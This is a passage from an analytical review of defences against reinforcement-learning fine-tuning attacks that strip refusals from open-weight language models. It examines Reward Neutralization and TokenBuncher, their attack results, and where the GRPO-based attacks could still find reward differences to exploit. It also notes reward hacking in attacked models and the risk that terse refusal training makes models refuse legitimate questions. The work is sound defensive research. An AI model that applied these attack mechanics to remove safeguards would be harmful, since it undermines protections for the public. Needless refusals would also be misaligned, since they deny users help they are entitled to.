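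3. GRPO compares the ratings and makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

Suppose that in a group of four answers, a bare refusal gets a reward of 10, a refusal with a reason gets 5, a refusal with lawful suggestions gets 3, and partial instructions get 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of about +1.5, +0.1, −0.4 and −1.2. Training then makes the bare refusal more likely, but it makes the refusal with lawful suggestions less likely, along with the partial instructions.

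Training lasts at most 120 iterations. On all three models that Cao trained, the defensive reward fluctuated at first and settled around steps 60 to 80. Each domain has its own training run, but all use the same scoring rule because it depends on the form of a refusal, not its subject.

An attacker will later run the same kind of algorithm with roughly the opposite reward, but the defender has the advantage of going first. When defence training starts, the model's refusals still differ in length and detail, so the defensive reward can distinguish between them. If the training works, the attacker receives a model whose answers hardly differ. The same algorithm then has much less variation to learn from, and the attack may take more steps than the defence did.

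### Does the argument hold?

Cao's case rests on three premises and a conclusion:

- RL changes a model by exploiting differences in reward between its answers.
- An attacker's scorer gives all terse refusals about the same low reward.
- Training on a few dozen prompts makes the model refuse tersely throughout the harm domain.
- An attack in that domain therefore finds no differences in reward, and stalls.

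RL does depend on differences in reward, but Cao applies this argument too broadly, claiming that the defense also protects against preference-based training such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of texts, one marked as better than the other, and an attacker can supply the harmful text without needing the defended model to write any. At most, the argument covers training that learns from the model's own answers.

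The mathematics goes wrong in the claim that terse refusals earn the same reward. Cao's formal goal is a low average reward that stays roughly constant across harmful prompts, but GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and in Cao's own approximation of GRPO only the ranking of those answers matters. A model could average 0.2 on every prompt and still give one answer in 45 that scores 9. With 16 answers per prompt, about 30% of groups would contain at least one such answer, and GRPO would reinforce it.

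The argument only works if answers get the same score, and whether terse refusals do depends on the scorer. The scores that Cao prints beside sample answers are all whole numbers. If the scorer always gives whole numbers, two differently worded short refusals can both get exactly 0. The continuous scorer that Feng and colleagues used would rarely produce such ties. Cao may therefore have tested the defence against a scorer that happens to suit it.

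*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how five public reward models and GPT-4o scored the same set of answers, which ranged from a flat refusal, through refusals with a reason or a redirection, to full compliance. The rankings differed between scorers. Several ranked the flat refusal highest when the user had a malicious motive, while two ranked full compliance highest on harmful-looking requests regardless of motive.

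This study compared different styles of refusal, so it doesn't show how far apart two flat refusals would score. It does show that an attacker can choose among scorers that rank responses differently, so a defence that makes refusals score almost the same under one scorer may not do so under another. For any two different texts, some reward will rank one above the other, if only by length.

But an attacker can succeed only with a ranking that leads towards compliance. Cao did not measure whether the remaining differences between terse refusals provide one. A direct test would sample many refusals from a defended model, score them with several scorers, and check whether the higher-rated ones are closer to answering the request.

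Cao argues that terse refusals spread through a whole domain because RL shapes behaviour more broadly than SFT, which ties particular answers to particular prompts. Cao did not train an SFT version for comparison. Feng and colleagues also used RL to make their defence carry over to unseen prompts, but they trained on 10,000 harmful prompts, over a hundred times as many as Cao used per domain.

The test for this kind of spread used 20 new prompts per domain. Before any attack, the defended models scored between 0.0 and 0.1 on Cao's 0–10 harmful score. The undefended models scored between 0.0 and 0.3, so these figures show only that all the models refused. Measuring the length of the refusals would have been more informative. The sample is also so small that a model could refuse all 20 prompts tersely and still give a different kind of answer to up to 14% of the prompts in the domain (at 95%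 confidence).

Cao thinks the defender has the advantage, because the defender only has to establish one pattern of refusal per domain, while the attacker has to discover something to exploit. But the advantage could equally lie with the attacker, who needs only one gap in a domain the defender must cover completely. The defender also has many domains to cover. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard list of 14 categories of harm, though at Cao's rate, covering them all would take only 14 training runs and 840 to 1,120 prompts.

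The harder problem is that an open-weight model needs all these defences at once. In the preprint, Cao does not report whether they can coexist in one model, or whether an attack in an unprotected domain would weaken the refusals in a protected one. Tian and colleagues found with their general harmful dataset that such spillover is possible in attacks by imitation.

### The 200-step attack

Cao attacked three open-weight models, each with and without the defence, in the domains of biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The attacks used GRPO for 200 steps. The defence and the attacks used the same hardware and training settings. The harmful scores below are on Cao's 0–10 scale.

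| Model | Before the attack | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, undefended | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, undefended | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

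After 200 steps, the undefended models scored 9.0, 7.9 and 7.3, and the defended ones 1.8, 2.0 and 0.0. This is a large difference, especially since the defence took at most 120 iterations, fewer than the attack. The defence worked best on Ministral-8B, which reached 5.8 by step 20 without it but scored 0.0 at every measurement with it, as one would expect if every sampled answer earned zero.

The defended Qwen2.5-7B's score, by contrast, stayed near zero for 50 steps, then climbed to 1.5 at step 100 and 2.0 at step 200. This rise under RL suggests that some answers received higher rewards than others and that the attack was reinforcing them. Without the defence, the same model passed 2.0 at about step 40 (by interpolation), so the defence seems to have slowed the attack about fivefold up to that point. If the defended model continued along the same path at a fifth of the speed, it would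 score 7.9 at around step 1,000, but its score might equally have levelled off. A 200-step attack is too short to show whether the defence stops the attack or only delays it, and a fivefold delay would not matter much to an attacker who can leave a machine running overnight.

Qwen2.5-7B is also an exception to Cao's claim that undefended models deteriorate to scores of 7–9 within 50 steps. Undefended, it scored 2.5 at step 50 and only 4.8 at step 100. The claim holds for the other two models. Because Qwen2.5-7B deteriorates most slowly under attack, it gives the weakest evidence for the defence within a fixed number of steps.

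LLaMA3-8B shows why a score below 2 may not be a comfortable margin. The undefended version scored 1.0 at step 20 and 8.9 at step 50. Cao calls such jumps tipping points and argues that the defended models have none. But the defended LLaMA3-8B scored 1.5 at step 20, higher than the undefended version, and stayed between 1.1 and 2.0 for the rest of the attack. It did not jump in 200 steps, which is encouraging, but its answers no longer all scored zero.

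The scores are also averages. A model could average 2.0 by giving every prompt a mild answer that scores 2, which would make it nearly harmless. A model that refuses seven prompts in nine and answers the other two with fully harmful text scoring 9 could have the same average, yet it would be useful to a criminal. The table also combines the two domains, so success in one could partly hide failure in the other.

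Cao prints one answer from each kind of model to a question about making a toxic gas, after 185 steps of attack. The defended model wrote, "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." Cao presents this as an example of the defence working, and the answer is useless to an attacker, but it isn't a refusal. The preprint predicts "negligible policy changes" under attack, so the model should still have given a short, grammatical refusal. Instead, the attack evidently changed the parameters enough to make this answer incoherent, as one would expect if GRPO was amplifying tiny, meaningless differences between refusals.

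So the defence may work partly by sending the attack in a useless direction until the model's language breaks down. That might be a good outcome for a defender, but it calls for a different argument, and it makes the harmful score harder to interpret, because a model can score low either by still refusing or by producing nonsense.

The undefended model's answer to the same question is nonsense too, a long string of repeated phrases about unstable and volatile chemicals. Cao describes it as detailed and technical harmful content, but none of it is usable. If the scorer rated text like this highly, some of the high scores late in the attacks reflect reward hacking rather than real help with harm. An attacker could avoid producing such nonsense by stopping training early. Another undefended model in the preprint gave fluent instructions after 20 steps, while none of the defended models reached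 a high score at any measured step. The defence still looks useful, but the score gap at step 200 probably overstates how much harm it prevented.

### What Cao did not test

The most important omission is a control group. The defended models give terser refusals than the undefended ones, but they have also had up to 120 extra iterations of training to refuse requests in the domains under attack. Extra training of any kind might have made them more resistant. Isolating the effect of terseness would require a second set of models trained with the same amount of RL on the same prompts, but rewarded for polite refusals with reasons and alternatives. If those models resisted the attack equally well, the theory behind Reward Neutralization would be wrong even though the method worked.

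Cao also states that earlier defences fail against RL, but did not test any of them in this experiment. All the attacks used GRPO and one kind of reward, although the preprint claims protection against every RL algorithm and every reward. None used SFT, alone or before RL, and none was adapted to the defence. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, surveyed 15 recent defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that their developers had also mostly tested them against fixed attacks.

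Cao says that the method preserves normal functionality, but reports no tests of ordinary usefulness, such as scores for mathematics, general knowledge or harmless conversation. This omission matters because the training set, as Cao describes it, contains only harmful prompts, and the reward is highest for a short refusal. A model that answered every question, harmless or not, with "I can't help with that" would therefore get a perfect score. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, included harmless prompts in training to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and checked for needless refusals afterwards.

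The omission is most serious for questions near the edges of a protected domain. A model trained to refuse questions about biochemical hazards will also get questions from students about how nerve agents affect the body, and from people who have just mixed two cleaning products by accident. It is unknown whether the model would refuse to answer them.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. *TokenBuncher*, published three months later, does not include Reward Neutralization in its experiments. Cao presents Reward Neutralization as the first defence designed against RL fine-tuning attacks, while Feng and colleagues present theirs as the first effective one. The evidence for Reward Neutralization is therefore a single-author preprint that tested three models in two domains with a few dozen prompts. That is enough to justify testing the idea properly, but not enough for a company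 to rely on when releasing a model.

### The conflict with safe-completions

Unlike Cao, OpenAI was at the time training models to explain more. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It was meant to fix a weakness of models that learn only when to refuse. For example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but flatly refused a request for the same details in more suspicious wording. Its responses depended on the apparent intent of the question, and too little on what the answer would make possible.

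Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In an initial phase of SFT, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. RL then follows, with

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1. Safety is lower the more severely the answer violates OpenAI's content rules. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying needs in another way, such as by offering good alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

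A bare refusal is perfectly safe but barely helpful, so it might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A refusal with good alternatives might score 1 and 0.6, giving a reward of 0.6. Harmful instructions score 0 for safety, so their reward is 0 however helpful they are. The table compares this ranking with Cao's defensive reward and with the scores that similar answers received in Cao's attack.

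| Answer to a harmful request | Cao's defensive reward | Safe-completion reward | Cao's attack reward (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Highest | Low | 0 |
| Refusal with lawful alternatives | Lower | High | 2 |
| Harmful instructions | Low | Zero | 9 |

OpenAI and the attacker have opposite aims for harmful instructions, but both reward a refusal with alternatives more than a bare one. If Cao's theory is right, safe-completion training leaves a model poorly prepared to resist an RL attack, because its answers to harmful requests would be longer, more varied and already closer to compliance. Nobody seems to have tested this. Yuan and colleagues studied how models behave in normal use and did not attack them by fine-tuning.

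Their results show that a developer who chose terse refusals would give up some helpfulness. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On prompts with malicious intent, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale's definition, which assigns flat refusals the lowest score.

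Human reviewers, who worked without OpenAI's content rules, provide a better check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time, the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time, and the two tied otherwise. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained answers. OpenAI was testing its own method in these studies, but the results show no sign that explaining and redirecting made the answers more dangerous.

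### How users react to unexplained refusals

Independent studies also find that people dislike bare refusals. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people in the United States each judge eight prepared answers while playing someone with a harmless or malicious motive. Flat refusals got the worst ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Refusals with a reason or a redirection did somewhat better. General answers that left out the actionable details did best among the alternatives to full compliance, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. An earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Li and colleagues, likewise found that brief denials were more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

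User satisfaction can't settle how a model should refuse. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, even when they were playing someone with malicious intent, whom a developer has no reason to please. The harm that matters is to people whose legitimate questions the model refuses by mistake, and to people who ask for something harmful but would benefit from a different kind of help.

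How much explanations help seems to depend on how often users meet refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The system refused because of missing or conflicting information rather than safety concerns, so the result may not carry over exactly. If it does, the effect of Reward Neutralization on user satisfaction depends heavily on over-refusal, which Cao did not measure. A model that refuses only flagrant requests would rarely annoy ordinary users, though a short reason would still help when it did. If terse refusals spread to harmless questions, users would be dissatisfied even if the model explained itself.

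A terse refusal such as "I can't help with that" has the advantage of not lecturing the user. Li and colleagues examined 3,200 answers from 16 recent models to harmful prompts. Most of the models usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, and they often criticised the request itself. Li and colleagues argue that this can leave people feeling shamed or provoked, especially on sensitive subjects, but they did not measure users' reactions.

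For someone in distress, however, a refusal that offers no alternative could do harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studies refusals in mental health support through a survey of 53 users and professionals and 16 interviews. Respondents, on average, rated the long-term psychological effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). The study also uses the interviews to trace harms that arose before and after the refusal. A model that declines to discuss self-harm and offers no helpline or other support leaves the person to deal with the aftermath alone. Cao's two domains, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, avoid this problem, and terse refusals may make most sense in domains like these.

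A developer might also be able to keep the protection with a less curt refusal, because equal rewards require answers to be identical, not short. A fixed paragraph with a general reason and a helpline number would earn the same reward every time if the model always reproduced it word for word, though its length would make it harder to train than a five-word refusal. Alternatively, a company that builds a product on an open-weight model could display its own fixed explanation whenever the model gives its bare refusal. The model wouldn't generate the explanation, so an attacker who trains the weights would have nothing extra to reward.

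## Making refusals nearly identical and adding noise beneath them

TokenBuncher's training depends only on how concentrated the model's probabilities are for each next token. A program can calculate this directly, so TokenBuncher doesn't need a scorer that can recognise a terse refusal, as Reward Neutralization does. Feng and colleagues, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published TokenBuncher as a preprint in August 2025 and revised it for CCS 2026, a computer security conference.

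The method has two parts. The first trains the model to give nearly the same refusal every time it samples a reply to a harmful prompt. The second scrambles the probabilities of the tokens ranked below those in the refusal, so that an attack that removes the refusal mostly produces nonsense. The team chose this design after a simpler one failed.

### Lowering entropy directly

At each position in an answer the model has a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy at that position, and its average over an answer y of T tokens, are

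H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)  and  H̄(y) = (H₁ + … + H_T) / T

In the first design, the model wrote answers to harmful prompts, and training adjusted its parameters to reduce H̄ for those answers. Both Qwen models then had harmful scores of 0.00% on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but after a GRPO attack, the 7B model was nearly as harmful as an undefended one.

The preprint also gives results for the 3B model under four RL algorithms. Direct entropy minimisation lowered the StrongREJECT score from 75.52% to 49.52% after a GRPO attack and from 68.37% to 58.47% after an RLOO attack. It made almost no difference against PPO, and after a REINFORCE++ attack the defended model scored worse than the undefended one (84.66% against 79.23%).

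The way each algorithm compares answers may explain this pattern. Suppose the model always complies with one harmful prompt and always refuses another, so its entropy is low on both. GRPO and RLOO compare answers to the same prompt, so there is no difference for them to learn from. REINFORCE++ compares answers across prompts, so it reinforces the compliant answers over the refusals. PPO can do something similar while its second model is still poor at predicting rewards.

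Feng and colleagues blame the failure on prompts that the defender had not trained on, and the mathematics suggests why the training carried over to them so poorly. Changing the parameters can lower the average entropy in two ways:

∇E[H̄(y)] = E[∇H̄(y)] + E[H̄(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The first term makes the model more certain of each token in whatever answer it wrote. The second changes which answers it writes, making low-entropy ones more common. A program that samples an answer and then reduces its entropy follows only the first term, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling. A chat model usually tailors its refusals to the prompt, mentioning the specific drug or crime. Direct minimisation would make the model more certain of each tailored refusal it wrote during training, but a new prompt needs new wording, and the model may be as uncertain of that wording as before.

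### Entropy as a reward

TokenBuncher follows the second term. The model writes four answers to each harmful prompt, and each answer's reward is −H̄(y), so the most predictable one scores highest. If their average entropies are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 nats per token, the usual GRPO calculation gives advantages of about +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18, and training shifts the model towards the first answer.

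GRPO magnifies small differences between answers, which is a problem for a defender during an attack but useful here. Four answers with entropies of 0.010, 0.050, 0.060 and 0.080 would get the same advantages as four with entropies ten times as large, so the pressure towards uniformity does not fade as the answers become more alike.

Giving every harmful prompt the same generic answer is an easy way to earn this reward, and the trained model seems to have learned to do so. The paper shows its replies to four different requests. Each contains an apology, a statement that the model can't assist, and an invitation to ask other questions, in almost the same words, whereas the original model's refusals discuss the subject of each request. A stock refusal is also more likely to carry over to prompts the defender didn't anticipate.

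The reward does not depend on what an answer means. A fixed set of harmful instructions would receive the same reward as a fixed refusal, so the method relies on the model already refusing most of the time, and perhaps on refusals being more formulaic than detailed help. Encouragingly, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 21.50% of HarmBench prompts before the training and to none afterwards, although the entropy reward has no term that favors refusals.

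On harmless prompts, low entropy would be a defect. A model that always told the same story or wrote the same email would be dull to use. The later version of the training therefore mixes in harmless prompts with a different reward,

−β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

which penalises drift from the original model. As the published algorithm is written, the constant β hardly matters, because GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation and β cancels out. The balance between the two aims then depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind the defender includes.

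Without any noise, the 7B model trained with the entropy reward had a HarmBench score of 1.25% after the GRPO attack, compared with 40.50% for the one trained by direct minimisation. The two training runs may have differed in other ways, such as the harmless prompts, but a gap this large supports the decision to use RL.

### The Token Noiser

Lowering the entropy reduces the combined probability of all tokens except the most likely one, but it doesn't change how those other tokens rank. If "Sure" was the second most likely way to begin an answer, it remains second even at a thousandth of its former probability. Feng and colleagues saw this in the model trained by direct minimisation. A few steps of attack raised the probabilities of the suppressed tokens, and their old ranking again affected what the model wrote.

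*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* gives a reason to worry about this in its independent study of another defence, Booster, which prepares a model by simulating a step of harmful fine-tuning. After an attack, a model protected by Booster still looked safe when it always chose the most likely token, but not when it sampled tokens at random. The attack had moved probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones without changing which token was most likely.

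The Token Noiser tries to make the lower ranks useless. At each position of an answer to a harmful prompt, let y* be the refusal token that the model favours. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every other token v, then divides these numbers by their sum to get noise weights z(v) that add up to 1. The training minimises

L = −(1 − λ) · log p(y*) − λ · Σ z(v) log p(v), with λ = 0.1

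The first part keeps the refusal token on top, and the second pulls the rest towards the random weights. (The preprint prints the second part with the opposite sign and an extra factor of λ, but that would suppress the other tokens instead of adding noise, and the text describes the loss as cross-entropy, which has the form given here.)

In an invented example with a vocabulary of only five tokens, an attack lowers the score of "Sorry" until its probability falls from 99% to 10%. The softmax function keeps the other four tokens in the same proportions to each other, so each becomes 90 times more likely.

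| First token | No noise: before → after | With noise: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 99 → 10 | 99 → 10 |
| Sure | 0.80 → 72 | 0.10 → 9 |
| Here | 0.18 → 16.2 | 0.20 → 18 |
| lamp | 0.01 → 0.9 | 0.40 → 36 |
| }; | 0.01 → 0.9 | 0.30 → 27 |

Without noise, the attack produces a compliant opening 88% of the time. With noise, it does so 27% of the time, and most answers start with nonsense. In a real vocabulary, only a tiny minority of openings are useful, and the model must then produce one sensible token after another, so a coherent harmful answer is much less likely.

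But the attacker's reward can also favour particular tokens. Whenever "Sure" leads to a harmful answer, RL will raise its probability above that of "lamp". The noise slows the attacker by making such answers rarer, but the two tokens can still earn different rewards.

The program also applies the noise only along answers the model itself writes, which are nearly all refusals. It never trains on the text that would follow "Sure, here is how", so that text is scrambled only if the noise spreads beyond where the defender put it. The results show that it does, though unevenly.

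If the program draws fresh noise for each update, the noise averages out, and over many updates the average target gives every token below the favourite the same small probability. This is almost the same target as in label smoothing, which machine learning engineers usually use to make a model less overconfident. The defence then depends more on removing the tokens' old ranking than on the randomness.

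The noise also works against the goal of making refusals nearly identical. With λ = 0.1, the loss taken alone is lowest when the refusal token has a probability of 90% and the other tokens share the remaining 10%. Because Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, that distribution has an entropy of about 1.5 nats, which is high for a model that is supposed to be almost certain. With unrestricted sampling, a model that reached this target would produce a 20-token refusal with no stray tokens only about 12% of the time.

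TokenBuncher therefore alternates between the two aims. It uses only the entropy reward for the first eighth of training, then switches between entropy updates and noise updates, skipping harmless prompts during the noise updates. The standard run of 200 steps has 113 entropy updates and 87 noise updates. With 32 prompts in each batch and four answers to each prompt, the defender samples up to 25,600 answers, twice as many as the standard GRPO attacker.

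The finished model gives up some certainty in exchange for noise, so the guarantee that updates vanish as entropy approaches zero applies less well to it than to a model trained only for low entropy.

### Results under standard attacks

The team trained the three models on 10,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, then attacked each model for 100 steps with each of four RL algorithms. The attacker's prompts came from a separate part of the same dataset. The table gives the harmful scores after the attacks, in percent, with HarmBench first and StrongREJECT second.

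| Defended model | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.96 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 / 1.28 | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.96 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 1.60 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.92 |

The 24 scores average 0.60%. The paper's text reports 0.28%, which does not match its table. The same attacks on undefended models produced scores of 43% to 57% on HarmBench and 68% to 86% on StrongREJECT. The worst result for a defended model, 1.92%, corresponds to six harmful answers to 313 requests.

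RLOO was the least successful attack. Five of its six scores were zero, and it averaged 0.11%, compared with 0.86% for GRPO. One would expect this order if the defence leaves small differences in reward, since GRPO magnifies them and RLOO does not. But each score is based on a handful of answers, so the difference between the two attacks could also be due to chance.

The classifier labeled many answers from undefended models as safe even though another grader found them useful, so it may be lenient with the defended models too. Feng and colleagues had people label 480 answers and chose the classifier that best matched those labels. Even if it missed half the harmful answers from the defended models, the true rate of harmful answers would be below 4% in every cell of the table.

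The sampling rules matter more for the scores before an attack. The tests drew each token only from the 50 most likely, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability. If the refusal token has more than 95% of the probability at every step, these tests will always produce a refusal, however the remaining probability is distributed. All three defended models scored 0.00% before the attack. This fairly describes what an ordinary user would see, but it doesn't show how often the models might comply under unrestricted sampling. The scores after the attack are better evidence because the attack had a hundred fine-tuning steps to bring out any hidden compliance.

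Like the defended model in Cao's preprint, the attacked models stopped giving their original refusals. One reply begins "I'm sorry, but I Canulfill That" and continues in words joined by underscores. Another drifts into Dutch, and a third is mostly strings of letters and digits. The attack evidently kept changing the parameters rather than simply stalling for lack of a signal.

### What the noise adds

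The team repeated the standard GRPO attack on a version of the 7B model trained without the Token Noiser. All figures are percentages measured after the attack.

| Test | Undefended | Entropy reward only | Full TokenBuncher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench harmful score | 45.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| StrongREJECT harmful score | 78.59 | 2.24 | 0.32 |
| WMDP-evil accuracy | 65.34 | 46.67 | 7.96 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 89.20 | 89.00 | 68.80 |

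On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the noise adds little because the entropy reward alone preserves nearly all the refusals. But on WMDP-evil, a set of openly malicious multiple-choice questions, adding noise reduced the share the model answered correctly from 46.67% to 7.96%.

So the entropy-only model would refuse a written request for harmful instructions but often pick the right option when a question with a similar purpose offered four choices. The defence trained the model on ordinary BeaverTails questions, and the stock refusal may not have carried over to the multiple-choice format. The original model scored only 14.96% on WMDP-evil before any attack. Unless the entropy training made the model more likely to answer such questions, the attack taught it to comply with them while its HarmBench score stayed near zero. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that low entropy leaves RL nothing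 to learn from.

Guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 7.96% must usually be refusing or producing gibberish. The low score does not mean that it has forgotten the answers. The attack damaged the model without destroying it. Its GSM8K score fell from 87.60% to 68.80%, and it still scored 45.06% on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test.

The preprint's test of hazardous knowledge better separates that knowledge from refusal. The attacker trains the 7B model on a mixture of harmful prompts and questions from one field of WMDP, and the test uses other questions from that field in their original, neutral wording. The table gives the percentage the model answered correctly.

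| Field | Original model | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, entropy reward only | Attacked, full TokenBuncher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73.25 | 77.95 | 72.85 | 65.62 |
| Chemistry | 52.25 | 61.75 | 59.50 | 48.88 |
| Cybersecurity | 50.33 | 67.16 | 62.21 | 55.65 |

The noise lowered accuracy by 7 to 11 points in each field compared with the entropy reward alone. In biology and chemistry, the attacked model ended up less accurate than the original. In cybersecurity, the defended model still improved by about five points, although the preprint describes the gains from harmful training as negative. Harmful scores after these mixed attacks ranged from 0.00% to 4.50%, a little higher than after the standard attacks.

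The attacked model still got nearly two-thirds of the neutrally worded biology questions right, so most of the knowledge remains. TokenBuncher protects against a model that will apply its knowledge to openly harmful requests, and it makes that knowledge somewhat less reliable under attack. A developer who wants to keep the facts from attackers would need another method, such as leaving those facts out of the training data.

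### A larger model and a reasoning model

Feng and colleagues tested two more models, using only GRPO for the attack. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, behaved like the smaller models. The attack raised its HarmBench score from 2.50% to 45.50% without the defence. With the defence, the score stayed at 0.00%, and the StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.00% to 0.32%. This suggests that the defence still works when model size increases from 8 to 14 billion parameters, but many open-weight models are far larger.

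The second, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes a long train of thought before its final answer. The attacker's scorer rated only the final answer. The figures are harmful scores in percent.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | HarmBench: before → after attack | StrongREJECT: before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 24.75 → 46.00 | 37.38 → 69.97 |
| TokenBuncher | 12.50 → 11.50 | 12.14 → 12.46 |

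The defence stopped the attack from making the model more harmful, but the model gave harmful answers to about one request in eight with or without an attack. A criminal could get a harmful answer without training the model, by repeating a question or asking several. One possible cause is that the model's long and varied reasoning may make it hard to converge on one stock refusal. Another is that the entropy reward does not depend on what an answer says, so it could have made the model more certain of some harmful answers.

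The attack's failure here is odd, because RL usually works well on a model that already complies one time in eight and so produces plenty of compliant answers to reinforce. If the model always complied with certain prompts and always refused the rest, GRPO would have received four equal rewards for each prompt and learned nothing. The same pattern may have helped direct minimisation against GRPO but not against REINFORCE++. Testing with an algorithm that compares rewards across prompts would show whether the model is really resistant, and so would counting how often its answers to the same prompt differ in harmfulness.

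The preprint listed reasoning models as an open problem, and these results don't solve it. Current models commonly reason before answering, so this limitation is more serious than the small size of the models tested.

### Effects on ordinary use

Feng and colleagues measured how much worse the defence makes the model for legitimate users, which Cao did not. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers before and after the defensive training, with no attack.

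| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.00 → 82.80 | 65.40 → 62.80 | 44.77 → 43.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.40 → 87.60 | 70.40 → 72.80 | 56.80 → 56.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.00 → 72.00 | 53.60 → 53.00 | 43.40 → 43.75 |

None of the scores moved by more than 2.6 points, and three of the nine went up. The two mathematics tests used 500 problems each, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Scores for the 14B model and the reasoning model changed by similar amounts. If the defence reduces mathematical ability or general knowledge, the reduction is too small for these tests to detect.

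Training a model to be predictable might also make it less creative. The team gave the 7B model prompts based on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which ask for things like unusual uses for everyday objects, and compared the entropy of its answers with the original model's. The two distributions were very similar, which shows that the low entropy has not spread to harmless open-ended tasks. Entropy only measures variety, though, so the test doesn't show whether the ideas are good.

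The most likely drawback of training one refusal into a model so firmly is that it will refuse needlessly. The MMLU-Pro results are somewhat reassuring, because that test includes biology and chemistry, and a model that had started refusing technical questions in those subjects would have lost more than a point or two. But exam questions rarely sound suspicious. Questions from a nurse about overdoses or from a programmer about how malware spreads would be a harder test, and closer to what real users complain about.

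Developers who build on open-weight models also need to be able to fine-tune them. The team trained the defended Qwen2.5-3B on two harmless tasks. They used SFT on 5,000 worked solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and RL on GSM8K. On both tasks, the defended model improved at about the same pace as the original.

The defence survived harmless training, which sometimes wears away ordinary safety training. When the team then attacked the two fine-tuned models with RL, the harmful scores were 0.00% and 0.25% on HarmBench, and 0.64% and 0.00% on StrongREJECT.

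Both tasks involve arithmetic, which has little in common with the protected prompts. It is less clear whether a hospital could still fine-tune the model on toxicology, or a security firm could train it to analyse attacks. Their training, like an attack, would have to move probability away from refusals on prompts that look harmful, and it might bring up the same noise. If the defence cannot distinguish these users from criminals, it would make the model less useful in the fields where its knowledge is most sensitive.

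### Comparison with Reward Neutralization, and outside tests

Feng and colleagues do not compare TokenBuncher with Cao's method, Reward Neutralization. Their preprint mentions it only to object that it depends on a reward model, lacks implementation detail and was not tested on public datasets. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show which method works better, and the published results can't be compared because the two studies used different prompts, scorers and scales. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.0 out of 10 under Cao's attack and 0.75% on HarmBench under the GRPO attack on TokenBuncher, and one figure can't be converted into the other.

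TokenBuncher nevertheless has the better evidence behind it. It was tested against four RL algorithms, while Reward Neutralization was tested against one. Its developers also measured the effects on ordinary use, removed a component to see what it contributed, and released their code. A direct comparison of the two defences on the same model, using the same attack prompts, would help most now. It could include a version trained by SFT to give one fixed refusal, to show whether either method improves on this obvious, simpler alternative.

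No independent test of TokenBuncher seems to have appeared. Its low scores come from its own developers, who also chose the settings of the attacks against it. Outside tests of other defences show why an independent test is needed. *TamperBench* (2026) rebuilt a defence called RSN-Tune, found that it had little effect at the learning rate its developers had published, and used a higher one. Its results for another defence, SDD, broadly agreed with the original paper but did not match it exactly. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences of this general kind erode as harmful training continues, and varies both the attacker's learning rate and the length of the attack.

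## Defences that falsify answers or break the attacked model

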